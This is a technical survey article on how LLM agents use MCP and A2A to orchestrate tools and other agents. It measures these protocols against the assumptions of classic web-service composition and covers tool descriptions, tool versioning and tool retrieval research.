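# LLM agents as orchestrators of tools and other agents, and where the assumptions of service composition fail

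## What service composition assumed before language-model agents

Service composition is the field of software engineering concerned with building applications from independently made services. A service is a software function that its owner offers over a network, through a stated interface, for use by other people's programs. For example, a travel site might combine an airline's booking system, a currency converter and a map that returns driving times. The field took shape around 2000, with the first standards for web services. In practice, human developers did most of the composing, deciding in advance which services a program would call and in what order. Programs built on large language models (LLMs) now do part of this work. They find services, choose among them, call them in sequence and hand parts of a task to other LLM-based programs, often without a plan written beforehand. How far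 the older methods still apply depends on what they assumed.

A composition depends on contracts, which state what each component requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return. For example, a flight-booking service might require a flight number, a passenger's name and a payment card, and guarantee a ticket or an error message within ten seconds. The caller does not need to know which database the airline uses. Huhns (2006), in *A Research Agenda for Agent-Based Service-Oriented Architectures*, cites Amazon as an early success. The company split one very large program into hundreds of services that shared no data and could be accessed only through their interfaces. A single visit to the site came to involve calls to more than 100 of them.

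Services can be composed by orchestration or choreography. In orchestration, one component decides which services to call and in what order. In choreography, there is no central controller, and each service responds to its peers' messages according to a shared protocol. In an example from Huhns, one service gives stock prices in dollars and another converts currencies. Under orchestration, the client asks for the price of IBM stock, receives $100, sends that to the converter and gets back an amount in yen. Under choreography, the price service would send its result and a description of the workflow directly to the converter, and the client would receive a reply only from the converter. Orchestration became the more common approach in practice. Polleres, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services* that the standards work on choreography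 got no further than the candidate stage, in 2005, and that today's agents also mostly assume central control.

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it judges the task done. Many of its actions are calls to tools, which are functions or services with a published name, description and list of parameters. An agent that decides which components to call is an orchestrator in the old sense. It may also give part of the task to a worker agent, which returns a result. Open standards now exist for connecting agents to tools (the Model Context Protocol, MCP) and to other agents (Agent2Agent, A2A). The biggest change is in the request. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional service usually receives a fully specified request and returns a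 bounded response, whereas an agent may receive an under-specified goal and work out how to pursue it.

Suppose an employee asks such an agent to book a trip to a two-day conference in Lisbon, with at most $1,500 for the flight, hotel and local transport together. The agent has to find tools that can search for flights and hotels, compare offers, perhaps pass the hotel booking to a worker agent, pay, and file an expense claim afterwards. Travel was a favourite example in the service literature, and by 2003 researchers already had prototypes that planned trips much like this one.

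### Publish, find, bind

The basic pattern of the field is publish-find-bind. A provider publishes a description of its service in a registry, and a client finds the description there and binds to the provider, meaning that it connects to the provider and exchanges messages with it directly. The standards were UDDI for the registry, SOAP for the messages, and WSDL, the Web Services Description Language, for the description, which listed a service's operations and the format of the messages each one accepts and returns. For the Lisbon trip, an airline would publish its booking operation, and a travel program would find it under a heading for air travel and send it a booking. Because binding comes late, the program can replace the airline with a competitor without much rewriting, at least if the two interfaces are close enough.

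This mostly remained an aspiration. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public registries, but all of them seem to have closed before 2010, as Polleres and colleagues report. In 2006, Huhns wrote that developers found services by hand, hard-coded the calls, and combined services manually or not at all.

Part of the trouble was that WSDL specified the format of messages but left their meaning mostly to human-readable comments. Researchers in Semantic Web Services tried to fill this gap by describing each service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects in formal logic, so that a program could reason about whether the service met a goal. These descriptions took a great deal of effort to write, too few people wrote them, and work on the two main frameworks, OWL-S and WSMO, stopped around 2008.

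### Workflows, planners and optimisers

Software companies mostly favored workflows. Version 2.0 of the Business Process Execution Language (BPEL) became a standard in 2007. In BPEL, a developer specifies which services to call, in what order, and which to call in parallel, and an engine executes the process. If two services use different message formats, the developer usually writes the conversion too.

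A workflow could still adapt as it ran. *Adaptive and Dynamic Service Composition in eFlow* (Casati, Ilnicki and colleagues, 2000) described a Hewlett-Packard system in which a step could specify a rule for selecting a service instead of naming one. When the step started, a broker ran the rule and returned a suitable service from those available then. Authorised users could also change a process while it ran. In one example, a customer organising an award ceremony likes a restaurant's location and atmosphere but not its food, so the company adds a catering step to the process for him alone. To make such a change, eFlow suspended that one process and checked that the new version still contained every step in progress and kept the types of existing variables. It also applied further rules about transactions before resuming the process.

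*Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services* (McIlraith and Son, 2002) let a program work out the sequence of calls. It used a general travel procedure, written in the logic programming language Golog, that left open choices such as whether to fly or drive and which flight to take. Each user added constraints, such as never flying where the drive takes three hours or less, and an interpreter searched for a sequence of calls that followed the procedure and met the user's constraints. During the search, the interpreter ran look-ups, such as flight searches, but only simulated purchases, so it could back out of a bad choice without having bought anything. It produced a list of purchases that a person could approve before any were made.

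McIlraith and Son proved that this method gives the right result if look-ups don't fail, network trouble aside, and the facts they return stay true until the purchases go through. They thought it was reasonable to assume that flight schedules would stay the same for that long, but not stock prices. Where the facts might change, they suggested repeating the look-ups at execution. Their system connected to real websites but never bought anything, for practical and financial reasons.

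In the travel program that McIlraith and Son printed, the price cap applied to the air ticket. A budget for the whole trip is a harder requirement, because an acceptable flight and an acceptable hotel can together cost too much. Zeng, Benatallah and colleagues (2003), in *Quality Driven Web Services Composition*, treated it as an optimisation problem. They scored services on price, duration, reputation, reliability and availability, and chose the services for all tasks at once. Let y_ij be 1 if the plan uses service j for task i, and 0 otherwise; let p_ij be the price of that service and B the budget. The plan must then satisfy

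Σ_j y_ij = 1 for every task i, and Σ_i Σ_j p_ij · y_ij ≤ B.

Each task gets exactly one service and the total stays within the budget. Among the plans that meet these constraints, a solver looks for the one with the best weighted score on the five criteria.

Zeng and colleagues compared global planning, which chooses services for all tasks together, with choosing the best service for each task separately. For a composition of 20 tasks, global planning gave an average cost of $1,191 and a duration of 6,627 seconds over twelve runs, against $1,753 and 9,306 seconds for separate choices. For 40 tasks, choosing the services took only 1.6 seconds with global planning, against 0.7 seconds separately. The researchers had set up the services on a cluster of PCs, so we can't infer much about the size of the saving in real markets. But the reason for the saving applies generally, because someone who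 picks each item separately cannot offset a more expensive flight with a cheaper hotel.

### Eight assumptions

Beheshti and colleagues, who include Casati and Benatallah, propose to manage agents themselves as services, and they expect the field's old concepts to carry over, each of them harder to apply than before. Their paper is a manifesto, and it offers that expectation as a programme more than as a finding. The concepts rest on eight assumptions, some of which the older papers state and some of which show only in their methods:

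1. A description says what the component does.
2. Clients choose components for their function and quality.
3. It is possible to check the order of calls before execution.
4. A client can use a component without knowing its inner workings.
5. The same request gets behaviour within stated bounds.
6. Failures are independent, so reliabilities multiply.
7. A caller can retry a failed call or compensate for it, that is, take a further action that offsets its effects.
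8. Permitted calls add up to a permitted whole.

Some of these assumptions were universal, and others were simplifications that made a method work. Every approach assumed that one could use a component without knowing its internals, and the field would make little sense otherwise. As Huhns put it, "The interface is what matters." The assumption that services are chosen by function and quality was nearly as common, whether an eFlow broker applied a rule or a solver used five numbers for each service.

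Every approach also relied on descriptions, but researchers knew these were incomplete. Semantic Web Services were developed because WSDL left so much out. Huhns warned that a caller and a provider from different organisations might attach different meanings to the same service, with devastating results, and he wanted registries to certify the providers they listed. Many of these researchers therefore saw descriptions that specify what a component does as a goal that current practice had not reached.

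Accounts differ on how predictable the field assumed services to be. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Services Computing*, write that the classical view treated a service as a passive endpoint, stateless or deterministic in its state, whose makers had fully specified its behaviour at design time. That describes most of the services then in use, and Huhns complained that web services did nothing until somebody called them, but it doesn't describe all of the research. Cheng, Singh and Vouk, in *Verifying Constraints on Web Service Compositions*, called services "inherently autonomous" and described them as agents, years before language models. Huhns proposed to model the relation between two services as a commitment that one party owes the other. The party that owes it can cancel, usually by taking on another commitment in compensation, because something like a factory fire may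 prevent a vendor from delivering the goods.

The quality models also allowed for nondeterminism. Zeng and colleagues defined reliability as the share of past calls that a service had answered correctly within its published maximum time. They let duration vary around a mean, since a service that advertises five seconds may take 4.5 or 5.2. However, the field almost always assumed that a provider could state the bounds and that a service's record was a fair guide to its next call.

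Checking the order of calls in advance required service descriptions that specified which sequences were allowed. WSDL lists operations but not their sequence, so it cannot rule out a checkout before an order. Cheng and colleagues added to each description a finite state machine, which is a set of states and the permitted moves between them. Their algorithm followed every path through a composition and looked for calls that were illegal at that point. In an example with two sellers, it found a path on which the buyer tries to check out with a seller from whom she has ordered nothing. Services whose behaviour contained several loops remained an open problem. In *Simulation, Verification and Automated Composition of Web Services*, Narayanan and McIlraith also set out to test and verify compositions by automated reasoning.

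Such a check requires the whole composition to exist before it runs. eFlow relaxed this requirement by repeating the check at every change. McIlraith and Son's method built the sequence at run time but completed it before the first purchase. A fair version of the assumption is therefore that a program or person can inspect the next series of calls before it has consequences.

Multiplying reliabilities was plainly a convenience. Researchers commonly derived the quality of a whole from its parts. *Quality of Service for Workflows and Web Service Processes* (Cardoso, Sheth and colleagues, 2004) computed a workflow's quality automatically from the attributes of its individual tasks. Zeng and colleagues took the availability of a plan to be the product of its services' availabilities. They treated reliability the same way but counted only the services on the slowest path through the plan, which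 is odd because a failed hotel booking spoils the trip even when the flight booking takes longer. If five services each answer correctly 99 percent of the time, the product is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. That figure is right only if the services fail independently, which two services in the same data centre do not. Products also suited the solver, which could handle only sums, because a logarithm turns a product into a sum: log(r₁ · r₂) = log r₁ + log r₂.

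Compensation depended on the process designer. In eFlow, the designer could mark part of a process as a transactional region. If that part could not finish, the engine aborted the services still running and executed a compensating action for each completed one, so that in effect either all of the region happened or none of it. This guarantee depends on how fully the compensating actions undo the completed services. Casati and colleagues' example of a region includes guest registration, which a company can cancel, and advertisements and invitations, which people may already have read. McIlraith and Son avoided much of this difficulty by buying nothing until the plan was complete.

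The assumption these papers state least openly is that if each call is permitted, the combination is permitted too. Each step in eFlow came with a list of the data it could read or change, and other rules governed who could start or alter a process. A user could change many running processes at once only with the right to change every one of them, so permission for the whole amounted to permission for each part. The field did recognize the problem with spending. Zeng and colleagues needed a constraint on the total because purchases that are acceptable individually can together exceed the budget. eFlow listed the data each step could read but had no corresponding limit on what the steps could do in combination.

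## How tools and agents describe themselves

The first of the eight assumptions is that a component's description specifies what it does. WSDL satisfied this only in part. Many agents now work from descriptions in two newer formats, MCP for tools and A2A for other agents. Anthropic proposed MCP, and Google published A2A in April 2025. MCP is the more widely used of the two. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the MCP development kits.

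### A tool call from listing to result

An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The application that runs the agent, known as the client, sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. Suppose a hotel site offers this one to the agent planning the Lisbon trip:

```json
{
  "name": "find_hotel",
  "description": "Find the cheapest free room in a city",
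  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string" },
      "check_in": { "type": "string", "description": "yyyy-mm-dd" },
      "nights": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["city", "check_in", "nights"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "hotel": { "type": "string" },
      "price": { "type": "number" }
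    },
    "required": ["hotel", "price"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool on its server, and the description is free text. The input schema lists the arguments a caller may send and the type of each. An optional output schema does the same for the result. Both schemas use JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data.

The client puts this definition into the model's context window together with the employee's request. If the model calls the tool, it outputs the name `find_hotel` and the arguments Lisbon, a check-in date and two nights. The client sends these to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server searches for a room and returns the name of a hotel and a price of, say, 240. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers this exchange, requires a server with an output schema to return results that match it, and recommends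 that the client check them. The client then adds the result to the context window, and the model chooses its next action.

Errors come back in two forms. A malformed request or an unknown tool name produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the request is well formed but the server can't act on it, for instance because the departure date is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and a plain-text explanation, which the model can use to correct the date and try again. If the server needs more information, such as a user name, it can ask for it, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

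### The July 2026 version of MCP

Before July 2026, a Model Context Protocol client generally had to open a session before calling a remote server. The two sides exchanged a handshake, and the server issued a session identifier that every later request had to carry. This tied the client to one running copy of the server, unless all the copies shared their session records. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the version of 28 July removed both the handshake and the session, and each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Any copy of the server can therefore answer any request, which makes a busy service much easier to run. A client can still request a server's capabilities in advance.

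Tool lists also became cacheable, so a client can store a list and reuse it. The server specifies how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat the list as fresh, and whether different users may share the stored copy. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) is five minutes. This lifetime is only a hint, and the server may change its tools before the time runs out. It can notify clients of the change, but only those that have subscribed to such notices. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the Python development kit sets the lifetime to zero by default, so a client that follows the hint will treat every list as out of date on arrival.

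Support for long jobs moved into an optional extension called Tasks. A server that supports it can answer a call with a task identifier instead of a result. The client can then check on the task at intervals, supply any input the server requests, or cancel the task.

Without sessions, the protocol no longer links one call to the next, so a server that needs such a link has to issue an identifier for the model to repeat in later calls. In the specification's example, `create_basket` returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model passes this as `basket_id` whenever it calls `add_item`, while the contents of the basket stay on the server. When they released the candidate version in May, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol argued that this is often better than a hidden session, because the model can see the identifier, combine it with identifiers from other tools and pass it to a later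 step. They based this on their experience and gave no measurements.

A drawback of this arrangement is that a purchase now depends on the model copying the basket's identifier correctly, perhaps many calls after it first appeared. A workflow engine such as eFlow kept such values in variables. The specification also advises servers to check the caller's rights on every call, because knowing a basket's identifier should not be enough to use the basket. If baskets expire after a day, it recommends saying so in the description of `create_basket`, where the model can read it.

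### One agent delegates to another

Agents use A2A to hand work over to other agents. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide, explains it through four kinds of object: the Agent Card, the task, the message and the artifact.

Suppose the Lisbon agent delegates the room booking to a hotel chain's agent. Its client first fetches the chain's Agent Card, a JSON file at a fixed path on the chain's web domain. The card gives the agent's name, description and version, the addresses and protocols for reaching it, and how to authenticate. It also lists the agent's skills, each with a name, a description, tags and sample requests. The client takes the first address whose protocol it supports and sends a message there, such as "Book two nights near the conference centre for under $500." A message can contain text, files, links or structured data.

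The hotel agent may answer a simple request with a single message. Otherwise it creates a task, which has its own identifier and is always in one of nine states. Two are active (submitted and working), and two are interruptions, in which the agent waits for input or authorisation. Four are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. The ninth, unspecified, exists only because the data format requires a default value. The booking might go from submitted to working, stop for input while the hotel agent asks whether a shared bathroom is acceptable, return to working and end as completed. The agent returns the booking confirmation as an artifact, the term for anything a task produces. Sending another message to a task in a final state causes an error.

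By default, the client's first request stays open until the task finishes or stops for input or authorisation. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but not for twenty minutes of research. For longer jobs, the client can ask for an immediate reply and then poll for the task's state, receive updates over an open connection, or register a web address where the other agent can send them.

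Throughout this exchange, the Lisbon agent sees only the card, the messages, the changes of state and the artifacts. The hotel agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden. Huhns wanted the same separation between a service and its users, but A2A applies it to a component that makes its own plans. Because the hotel agent's work is hidden, "completed" is its own report, and the protocol gives the Lisbon agent no independent way to confirm that a room is reserved.

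### What the schemas leave out

The output schema of `find_hotel` guarantees that the price is a number, but it doesn't specify whether 240 is the price per night or for the whole stay, whether it is in dollars or euros, or whether it includes tax. A result with any of these meanings would pass every check, and an agent with $1,500 to spend could badly miscalculate its budget. The specification's weather example has the same weakness. Its schema requires the temperature to be a number, but only a comment gives the unit as Celsius, so a server that returned a Fahrenheit reading of 72 would still conform.

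Developers could put more into schemas than this, such as a currency field with a fixed list of permitted values. Since July, MCP has allowed schemas to state alternatives and conditions, such as a rule that the caller must give either a number of nights or a check-out date. But a schema describes the data in a single call or result, so it can't state that the call will charge a credit card, or that a booking must exist before anyone can cancel it. MCP allows optional annotations about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

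An MCP tool definition has no standard field for any of the five quality criteria that Zeng and colleagues' solver used. It also has no standard way to express how uncertain a result is. A developer can add a margin of error to the output schema, but another developer may give it a different name or leave it out.

A2A cards have the same gap. Their technical capabilities are binding, so if a card doesn't declare push notifications, the agent must reject a request for them with a specific error. The skills on a card aren't binding, and as Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide, A2A defines no semantics for them, so a model or a developer's table has to match tasks to agents. Cards can now carry a digital signature, which lets a client confirm that nobody has altered the card since its publisher signed it, but not that the agent can do what the card advertises.

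The older standards dealt with the same problem in two ways, and the table compares them with the new ones.

| | Format of data | Meaning, preconditions and effects | Who interprets the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSDL | Schema | Comments | A developer, before the program runs |
| OWL-S | Defined inputs and outputs | Formal logic | A reasoning program |
| MCP | Schema, optional for results | Prose | A language model, as it works |
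| A2A | Accepted media types | Prose, tags and sample requests | A language model or a developer's table |

MCP leaves out nearly the same things as WSDL, but its descriptions are read by a model rather than a developer. A developer who found a WSDL comment unclear could test the service, ask its owner and then hard-code a call that worked. A model usually has to interpret an MCP description during the task, and it may interpret the same words differently next time. Anthropic describes tools as a contract between deterministic systems and non-deterministic agents. For example, an agent asked whether to bring an umbrella might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is.

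OWL-S was the more ambitious design, but its formal descriptions took too much work. Prose takes minutes to write and a language model can use it immediately, which is probably a large part of why MCP has spread much further. The assumption that a description covers what a component does is therefore better supported than it was under WSDL, because a program can now use the comments, though how much better depends on what people write in them.

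### Defects in tool descriptions

Tools and agents often come with very short descriptions. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. They drew up six criteria from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, and had three language models score every description from 1 to 5 on each. An average below 3 counted as a defect, or "smell".

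| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Limits not stated | 89.8% |
| No adequate guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameters poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or unhelpful examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56.0% |

Overall, 97.1 percent of the descriptions had at least one defect. The 23 servers that companies such as GitHub and PayPal maintained did not score significantly better than the 80 from the wider community. PayPal's whole description of its invoicing tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

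The effect of a vague description can be easy to miss. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a tool that returns historical share prices. Its description called for either a period or "start and end", but did not name the two date parameters or give their format. A model answering a question about one month used the period parameter instead and fetched several years of data. The answers were slow and expensive, but nothing failed outright.

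The headline figure reflects a strict standard, because a description could fail solely for lacking good examples, and the researchers later found that removing examples made no significant difference to success. The scores also measure only completeness and clarity, so a description can score well and still be false. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) also addresses this problem, reporting that mismatches between what agents expect and what a server supports have become common because providers may write whatever they like.

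Hasan and colleagues used a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains, including finance, navigation and web search, to test whether better tool descriptions help. They ran the benchmark's tools on requests that should succeed and requests that should fail, then had GPT-4.1-mini use the logs to rewrite the descriptions. Four models attempted the tasks with the new descriptions, and success rates rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 18.2 to 29.4 percent, while GLM-4.5 gained less than one point. However, the median number of steps rose by 67 percent, and the success rate fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and domain.

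It isn't clear how much of this came from the descriptions. For three of the models, the researchers took the results with the original descriptions from an earlier paper, which used a different search server. They ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next, a smaller model. Its success rate rose from 15.6 to 21.2 percent, which supports the main finding, but its average number of steps fell from 9.5 to 7.0. Qwen3-Next had received a shortened text because of its limited context window. The other three models took more steps, which may be due to their longer descriptions or to differences between the two papers' experiments. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at filling in what a description omits.

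Shorter descriptions sometimes worked better. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 57.5 percent of the time with the full description and 67.5 percent with only the purpose and the usage guidance. The guidance for the share-price tool included the fact that the end date had to be one day later than expected, which no caller could guess. The researchers think a muddled remark in the generated section on limits, about a contradiction in the original description, confused the model. No single combination of parts was best in every case. The useful part of a description seems to be the specific fact that a caller would otherwise get wrong, and someone who knows the tool well has to supply it.

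### When a tool changes after set-up

An accurate description can also go out of date. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the initial tools and retired another 22.1 percent. The study also tested a separate group of remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in twelve weeks.

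Liu and colleagues found that agents performed worse after such changes, even though an agent can read the new definition and so should cope better than a hard-coded program. They had a language model make the kinds of edits to 123 servers that real developers had made, such as adding a minimum-price parameter to a search for train tickets. On the edited servers, GPT-5.4 did 13.7 percent worse and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4 percent worse. Stale information can't explain the decline, because the agents had the new definitions. Adding and modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones had little effect.

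Other changes are invisible to the agent. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, describe one in GitHub's MCP server. If a caller creates a code repository without setting the optional privacy field, version 1.4 makes the repository private, and version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose a model needs to create a private repository, reads the definition from version 1.4, and correctly omits the field. While the call waits for the user's approval, an operator rolls the server back to version 1.3. The call is still valid, but it now creates a public repository. An MCP call includes the tool's name and arguments but nothing that identifies the definition the model read.

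Kim and Kang reproduced the fault with two old and two new copies of the server behind a program that assigned requests at random. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, the call requested a public repository. Keeping each client on one copy prevented this, as did setting the privacy field explicitly. The old MCP sessions often kept each client on one copy, but the July version was designed to make that unnecessary, so operators who stop doing it may lose a safeguard they didn't know they had. In other cases, the definition didn't show the difference in behavior. One release of DBHub, a database tool, changed data in what was supposed to be read-only mode, while a later release with the same relevant definition refused the identical call.

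The protocols' own version rules don't prevent this problem, because they cover how client and server communicate, and the GitHub fault occurred between two servers that communicated correctly. MCP now guarantees at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and a server returns an error if it doesn't support the version named in a request. A2A requests also name their version, and an agent can list both old and new versions on its card. This helps because, as Ghumare reports, version 1.0 broke every program written to read version 0.3 messages. An MCP tool definition, however, has no version field. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends that developers announce a new major version when they make a breaking change, and keep the old schema available for a while. It suggests putting the version number in the server's reply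 to the opening handshake, but MCP has since abolished that handshake.

A client can protect itself by pinning, which means storing the definition that the user approved and asking for approval again if it changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found that pinning the whole definition would trigger 2,004 requests for renewed approval across a collection of real tool updates, 807 of them for changes to only a description or title. Pinning only the input schema cut the total to 1,197. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop a tool from quietly gaining powers, but it would miss a change of unit from Celsius to Fahrenheit in a comment. Comparing only descriptions misses other changes. A version of the security scanner mcp-scan that did this gave no warning when a test server kept a file-reading tool's description but removed a restriction on its access and added a web address as a parameter.

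Pinning a definition also fails when the code behind it changes. Kim and Kang propose recording which implementation a call was meant for when the model makes the call. The system may also record one successor if source code analysis shows that this particular call would have acceptable effects there. In a test with six waiting calls, three would have stayed private under the replacement version and three would have become public. Their method completed the first three and blocked the others. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six, and approving the new release as a whole let all six through.

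This method requires someone to write and review a profile of each tool. The effort seems manageable, since four profiles covered 32 official releases and only three releases needed further review. The method also requires access to the source code, so it can't be used on an agent known only through its A2A card. The owner of such an agent can replace its model, tools or instructions without changing the card.

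## How an agent finds and chooses tools

The second of the eight assumptions is that clients choose components for their function and quality. An LLM agent makes this choice by reading the tool definitions in its context window. If there are too many tools to read, a search program first cuts the catalogue to a short list. The agent can then fail because the search left out a tool it needed, or because the model chose badly from the list.

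### The cost of listing every tool

The simplest design puts every tool definition in the context window, with no search. This works well with a dozen tools, but the client resends the whole list at every step, and providers charge by the token, or word fragment. In *Toollery* (2026), Tian and Guan of Huawei report that an agent with more than 200 skills and tools needed over 50,000 tokens and five seconds to answer a greeting.

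*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song et al., 2026) measured the problem at Alibaba Cloud, which offers thousands of operations for managing servers and networks. In two of the Qwen models, 120 tools from one networking product took up 166,000 tokens, and one of those models needed more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and write the call. Claude Opus 4.5 had room for 125 of the company's tools. Gemini 3 Flash, which has a context window of a million tokens, had room for 774, but the company's security product alone has more than 900.

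Agents also choose tools less accurately from long lists. On ToolBench, a public benchmark, a Qwen model that saw every definition chose the right tool 92.4 percent of the time with 15 tools and 78.2 percent with 640. In another test, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8 to 19 percent as the list grew. Tian and Guan found a similar gap on a set of 457 tools, with 77.0 percent accuracy for the full list and 83.7 percent for a list of ten. However, they used a newer model for the short list, so their result is better evidence about token use, which fell from 84,100 to 2,100, than about accuracy.

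In *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026), Chen studied cases where models called the wrong tool, measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. The right tool had received the most attention in 80 percent of these cases, against 21 percent expected by chance, so the models usually hadn't overlooked it. Moving or repeating the right tool's definition fixed at most 23 percent of the failures, while adjusting the model's internal state as it made the choice fixed between 59 and 91 percent. The models had only 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the largest ones may behave differently. For models like these, a shorter list helps mostly by removing competing tools, and the model can still choose wrongly among those that remain.

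### From a catalogue to a short list

Most tool searches combine two ways of comparing a request with a tool's definition. Word matching, for which BM25 is the standard formula, scores a tool by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. It works well for exact terms such as product names, but a request for "a room" may miss a tool that offers "accommodation". Vector similarity covers such cases. A model called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the search returns the tools whose lists are closest to that of the request.

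Alibaba Cloud runs both searches in its gateway, a program that sits between agents and tools and routes the calls. It merges the two rankings by adding reciprocal ranks:

score(t) = 1 / (c + r_word(t)) + 1 / (c + r_vector(t))

Here r_word and r_vector are tool t's positions in the two rankings, and c is a constant, commonly set to 60. With that value, a tool that comes second in both rankings scores 0.032, higher than the 0.028 for a tool that comes first in one and thirtieth in the other.

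In a catalogue of 3,616 tools, this method put the right tool among the top 15 for 98.2 percent of requests, compared with 83.1 percent for vectors alone and 67.7 percent for words alone. The model then chose correctly 81.6 percent of the time. Most errors therefore came after the search, which fits Chen's finding. In a separate comparison, choosing from 15 tools took an average of 6.2 seconds and 21,000 tokens, compared with 55.7 seconds and 506,000 tokens for a full list of 372.

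Some systems add a reranking step, in which another model reads the request together with each leading candidate and reorders the candidates. This can catch distinctions that are lost when the request and the tool description are embedded separately. Reading every pair is slower, so systems rerank only the top candidates.

A harder problem is that users describe goals, while developers write definitions in terms of operations and parameters. Tian and Guan had a language model write three sample requests for every tool in advance, then matched the user's request against these as well as the definition. Across about 79,000 skills, this raised the share of requests for which word matching ranked every needed skill in the top ten from 41.3 to 85.3 percent. On the 457-tool set, vector search already found the right tool 97.6 percent of the time, and the sample requests added less than half a percentage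 point.

Some requests contain almost nothing for a search to match. For example, Alibaba Cloud's customers sometimes send only the identifier of a server or an account. The gateway now uses a model to rewrite such requests, following rules that link identifier formats to kinds of resource. Li, Song and colleagues report that this raised the share of requests for which the right tool ranked in the top 15 from 80.8 to 99.7 percent.

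### Finding every tool a task needs

The Lisbon trip needs at least a flight search, a hotel search, a payment tool and an expense tool. Suppose the search returns three of the four. Its recall, the share of needed tools that it found, is 75 percent, which sounds respectable, but the agent can't finish the job. Completeness is a stricter measure. If R(q) is the set of tools that request q needs and L_k(q) is the top k results, then

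completeness at k = the share of requests for which R(q) ⊆ L_k(q).

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolRet, the usual test for tool search. It has about 7,600 requests and 43,000 tools, taken from existing datasets. Search models that do well on ordinary documents did poorly on it, which lowered the success rate of the agents that relied on them. Training search models on 200,000 tool-search examples raised the agents' success rate by 10 to 20 percent.

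An average over ToolRet can mislead, because 55 percent of its requests need only one tool. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, separated the requests by the number of tools they need. These are the results for bge-base, a general-purpose encoder, with each search limited to the tools of one source dataset:

| Tools needed | Recall in the top ten | Completeness in the top ten |
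|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 16.9% |
| 4 or more | 45.9% | 12.9% |

The ranking of search methods also changed. A retriever trained on tool data did worse than bge-base on requests that needed one tool, but better on requests that needed two or three. Someone who chose a search method by its score on single-tool requests could easily choose the wrong one for an agent that needs several tools, such as one that plans trips.

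Zhang also tested whether having a complete set of tools affects whether the agent succeeds. An agent attempted 60 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, using only the top 16 tools from a trained retriever. It succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the set was complete and on 2 of the other 39. Those 39 may have been harder, so Zhang reran them with exactly the right tools, and the agent succeeded on 26. The missing tools therefore explain most of the failures, though not all.

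Search often misses tools that a task needs because the request doesn't mention them. A customer who asks Alibaba Cloud for a load balancer may first need a private network to put it in. In the large catalogue, similarity search returned every such prerequisite for only 24.5 percent of requests, and letting the model search again raised this to 56.1 percent. The company now uses links between tools' schemas to work out in advance which tools supply inputs to others, and adds those tools to the search results. This found every prerequisite in the company's test.

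That method needs output schemas, which describe what a tool returns, but MCP makes them optional. None of the 257 tools in MCP-Bench, a benchmark built on real MCP servers, has one. When Zhang tried a similar method on MCP-Bench, it found no links from schemas, so a language model had to guess them.

Without such links, finding a complete set is difficult, and improving the odds takes training or many model calls. On AppWorld, methods that needed no training and made at most one model call per request found a complete set in the top 16 less than 10 percent of the time. A retriever trained on 90 labelled requests reached 32.8 percent. Letting a language model browse the catalogue app by app reached 30.1 percent without training, but took about five minutes and a median of 31 model calls per request. Zhang used one language model and fairly small encoders, so stronger ones may do better.

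### What searching costs

In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (October 2026), Partee, Stevens and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a working system requires. They work for Arcade, which sells the system, and outsiders can't reproduce the session results without Arcade's platform. The system's catalogue has about 8,200 tools, whose definitions come to 1.76 million tokens. The agent sees only three tools, which search the catalogue, run what the search finds, and list the available applications. For each part of a task that the agent describes, the search uses word matching, vectors and reranking to return five definitions.

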